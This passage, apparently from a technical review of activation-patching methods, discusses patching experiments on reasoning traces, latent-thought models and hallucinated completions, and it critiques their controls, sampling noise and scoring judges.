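1 − 0.998^2400 ≈ 99%.

The success rate of single patches is more informative. It ranged from 18% to 33% across Llama's layers and from 24% to 35% across Qwen's, well above the accuracy of direct answers.

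To check that the content of the vector matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems in Llama and turned each vector towards a random direction without changing its length.

| Cosine similarity to the original vector | Patches that still succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 33.3% |
| 0 | 20.7% |

So content matters for most of the successes. But 20.7% of 65,000 still works out to about 135 successes per problem from random vectors. If these are spread fairly evenly, random vectors would also solve nearly every problem at least once.

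The useful content of these vectors is less clear. A vector could carry part of the solution, or it could simply make the model start reasoning about a question already in its prompt. Much of the evidence fits the second possibility. In Llama, patches that led the model to write full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that led it to give only a number, which was little better than without a patch. Vectors from the first quarter of the trace, before most of the arithmetic, worked better than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%). Vectors from verbs such as "find" worked better than those from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%).

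Vectors from late in the trace seem to carry information closer to the answer. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens of output, patching in vectors from the last quarter of the trace solved the most problems, but only after they had tried at least 50 combinations of token and layer.

Patching also produced correct answers to all but six of the problems for which Llama's own trace was incorrect. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that an incorrect trace can still contain enough information for the right answer. However, each patch also gives the model a fresh attempt at the problem, and on average only 12.6% of the patches from incorrect traces worked. Patching in vectors from traces about other problems would help separate the two explanations, because those vectors could start the reasoning without supplying this problem's solution.

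### Reasoning in a fixed number of vectors

Some models reason in a fixed number of internal vectors instead of words, so the positions in any two runs match. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer transformer of this kind, with six "thought" positions, on a task with known intermediate results. Given 3, 4 and 5, the model must compute 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, and give the remainder after division by 50, which is 16.

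With the second input corrupted, restoring the marker that opens the thoughts could correct every answer. Restoring the first thought corrected about 80% and the second about 70% in earlier layers, while later thoughts corrected none, even though probes could read the intermediate result from all six thoughts. With the last input corrupted instead, restoring the thoughts never helped, but restoring the answer position did. The thoughts therefore supply the intermediate result, and the last input affects the answer without passing through them.

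When Liang and Pan gave the answer position access to only one thought, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy, so the zero for later thoughts doesn't mean they are all useless. Restoring the third alone may fail because the answer position still reads the wrong result from the first two.

### Correct and hallucinated continuations of one prompt

A model that samples its output can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this to get a clean and a corrupted run without changing the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times, and for 27 of them it gave at least two correct and two false completions. It sometimes correctly named the capital of Myanmar as Naypyidaw and sometimes named it as Yangon. The correct and false runs are identical until the first generated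 token, so any difference starts there.

The experiment replaced the residual stream at one layer, just after the first generated token, and let the model continue.

| Direction | Average over 28 layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| False state into a correct run | 68.5% became false | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| Correct state into a false run | 16.0% became correct | 33.3% (layer 24) |

Akarlar compares hallucination to a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. In the three controls for correction, patching in a correct state from another prompt produced a correct completion 12.5% of the time, as did patching in a false state from another run of the same prompt. Generating a new completion without a patch produced a correct one 10.4% of the time.

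The corruptions had no such controls, which makes the asymmetry hard to interpret. If the model rarely answers these prompts correctly, almost any disturbance of a correct run might lead to a false answer. A random patch into correct runs would test this.

The results also say almost nothing about which layers matter. Each rate comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. Even if every layer had a true corruption rate of 68.5%, the measured rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about

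√(0.685 × 0.315 / 24) = 9.5 percentage points.

The actual standard deviation across layers was 9.1 points. For corrections, chance predicts 7.5 points and the actual value was 6.5. The best-layer results are therefore about what one would expect from picking the highest of 28 noisy measurements. The paper describes these results as exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per setting, with the layers chosen in advance.

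### Changing the words or changing the state

Patching activations after the model has generated its first token doesn't change that token. If the model has already written "Yangon", patching in a state from a correct run can't remove the word, and later positions can still attend to it. This makes patching quite different from experiments that edit the written reasoning steps.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) estimates the importance of a sentence in a reasoning trace by having the model generate a different sentence at that point and continue to a new answer. Repeating this many times shows how the distribution of final answers changes. A simpler method is to delete the sentence. Both methods change the words along with every activation computed from them, so they test whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.

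Patching changes the model's internal state at a chosen position while leaving the text unchanged. Suppose a trace contains "16 − 3 = 13". Changing the text to "16 − 3 = 12" and letting the model continue tests whether later steps use the written result. Leaving "13" in the text but copying in the state from a trace with "12" tests whether later steps use what the model computed at that position. The answer may change after the text edit but not after the patch, because other layers and later positions can recover the number from the text.

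Either method can also miss a sentence that matters. After a sentence is resampled, the model may still state the same fact later, so the final answer stays the same. A patched model may also restate the fact, and it may have copies of the information at other positions. Resampling replaces the sentence with text the model would plausibly write, while a patched state may be inconsistent with the surrounding text. But resampling can't show which layer or component uses the sentence.

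A patch early in a response can affect the final answer through the network's states or by changing the words that follow. Researchers can isolate the effect through the states by using teacher forcing to feed the model the original text after the patch. The difference between the teacher-forced result and the result of free generation estimates how much of the effect passes through the written words.

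### When to patch and for how long

Patching the prompt once is enough to influence a whole response. Transformers usually store the keys and values of earlier positions while generating, so each new token can attend to what the later layers computed from the patched state. A patch to the prompt is also the easiest to interpret, because the model has not generated any text yet and the positions in the two runs still match.

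Patching at several steps is a stronger intervention, but it needs a source state for each step. After the texts diverge, the same step may produce a name in one run and a comma in the other. Akarlar patched layer 20 for one to four consecutive steps, and corrections rose from 12.5% (3 of 24 trials) to 33.3% (8 of 24). Akarlar takes this as evidence that correcting a false answer requires sustained intervention. However, the same one-step patch corrected 20.8% and 29.2% of trials in two other sweeps, so much of the increase could be chance.

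### Sampling noise and the judge

Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, and Mehrafarin and colleagues and Senthil Kumar both did this. But it follows only one of the responses the model might give, and a tiny change can reverse a close choice between two words and alter everything after it. With sampling, the researcher needs many completions of both the patched and the unpatched run, and should compare how often the behavior occurs in each on the same prompts. A behavior that occurs in 8 of 24 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 18% to 53%.

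The scoring method can also create apparent effects. Akarlar classified completions by searching for listed words and phrases, which can misclassify a sentence that mentions both Naypyidaw and Yangon. At layer 24, 12.5% of the patched completions counted as neither correct nor false. Scoring only the last number in a response can mark an answer correct even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. A program that checks that a response has no commas will also pass an empty response or comma-free nonsense, so a patch that ruins the output can be scored as a success.

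These errors matter most when a study counts a problem as solved if the judge accepts any one of many patched responses. A judge that wrongly accepts one response in 500 would produce the 99% in the earlier calculation even if no patch worked. Researchers could detect such mistakes by reading a sample of the accepted responses, or by running the same judge on an equal number of unpatched or randomly patched responses.
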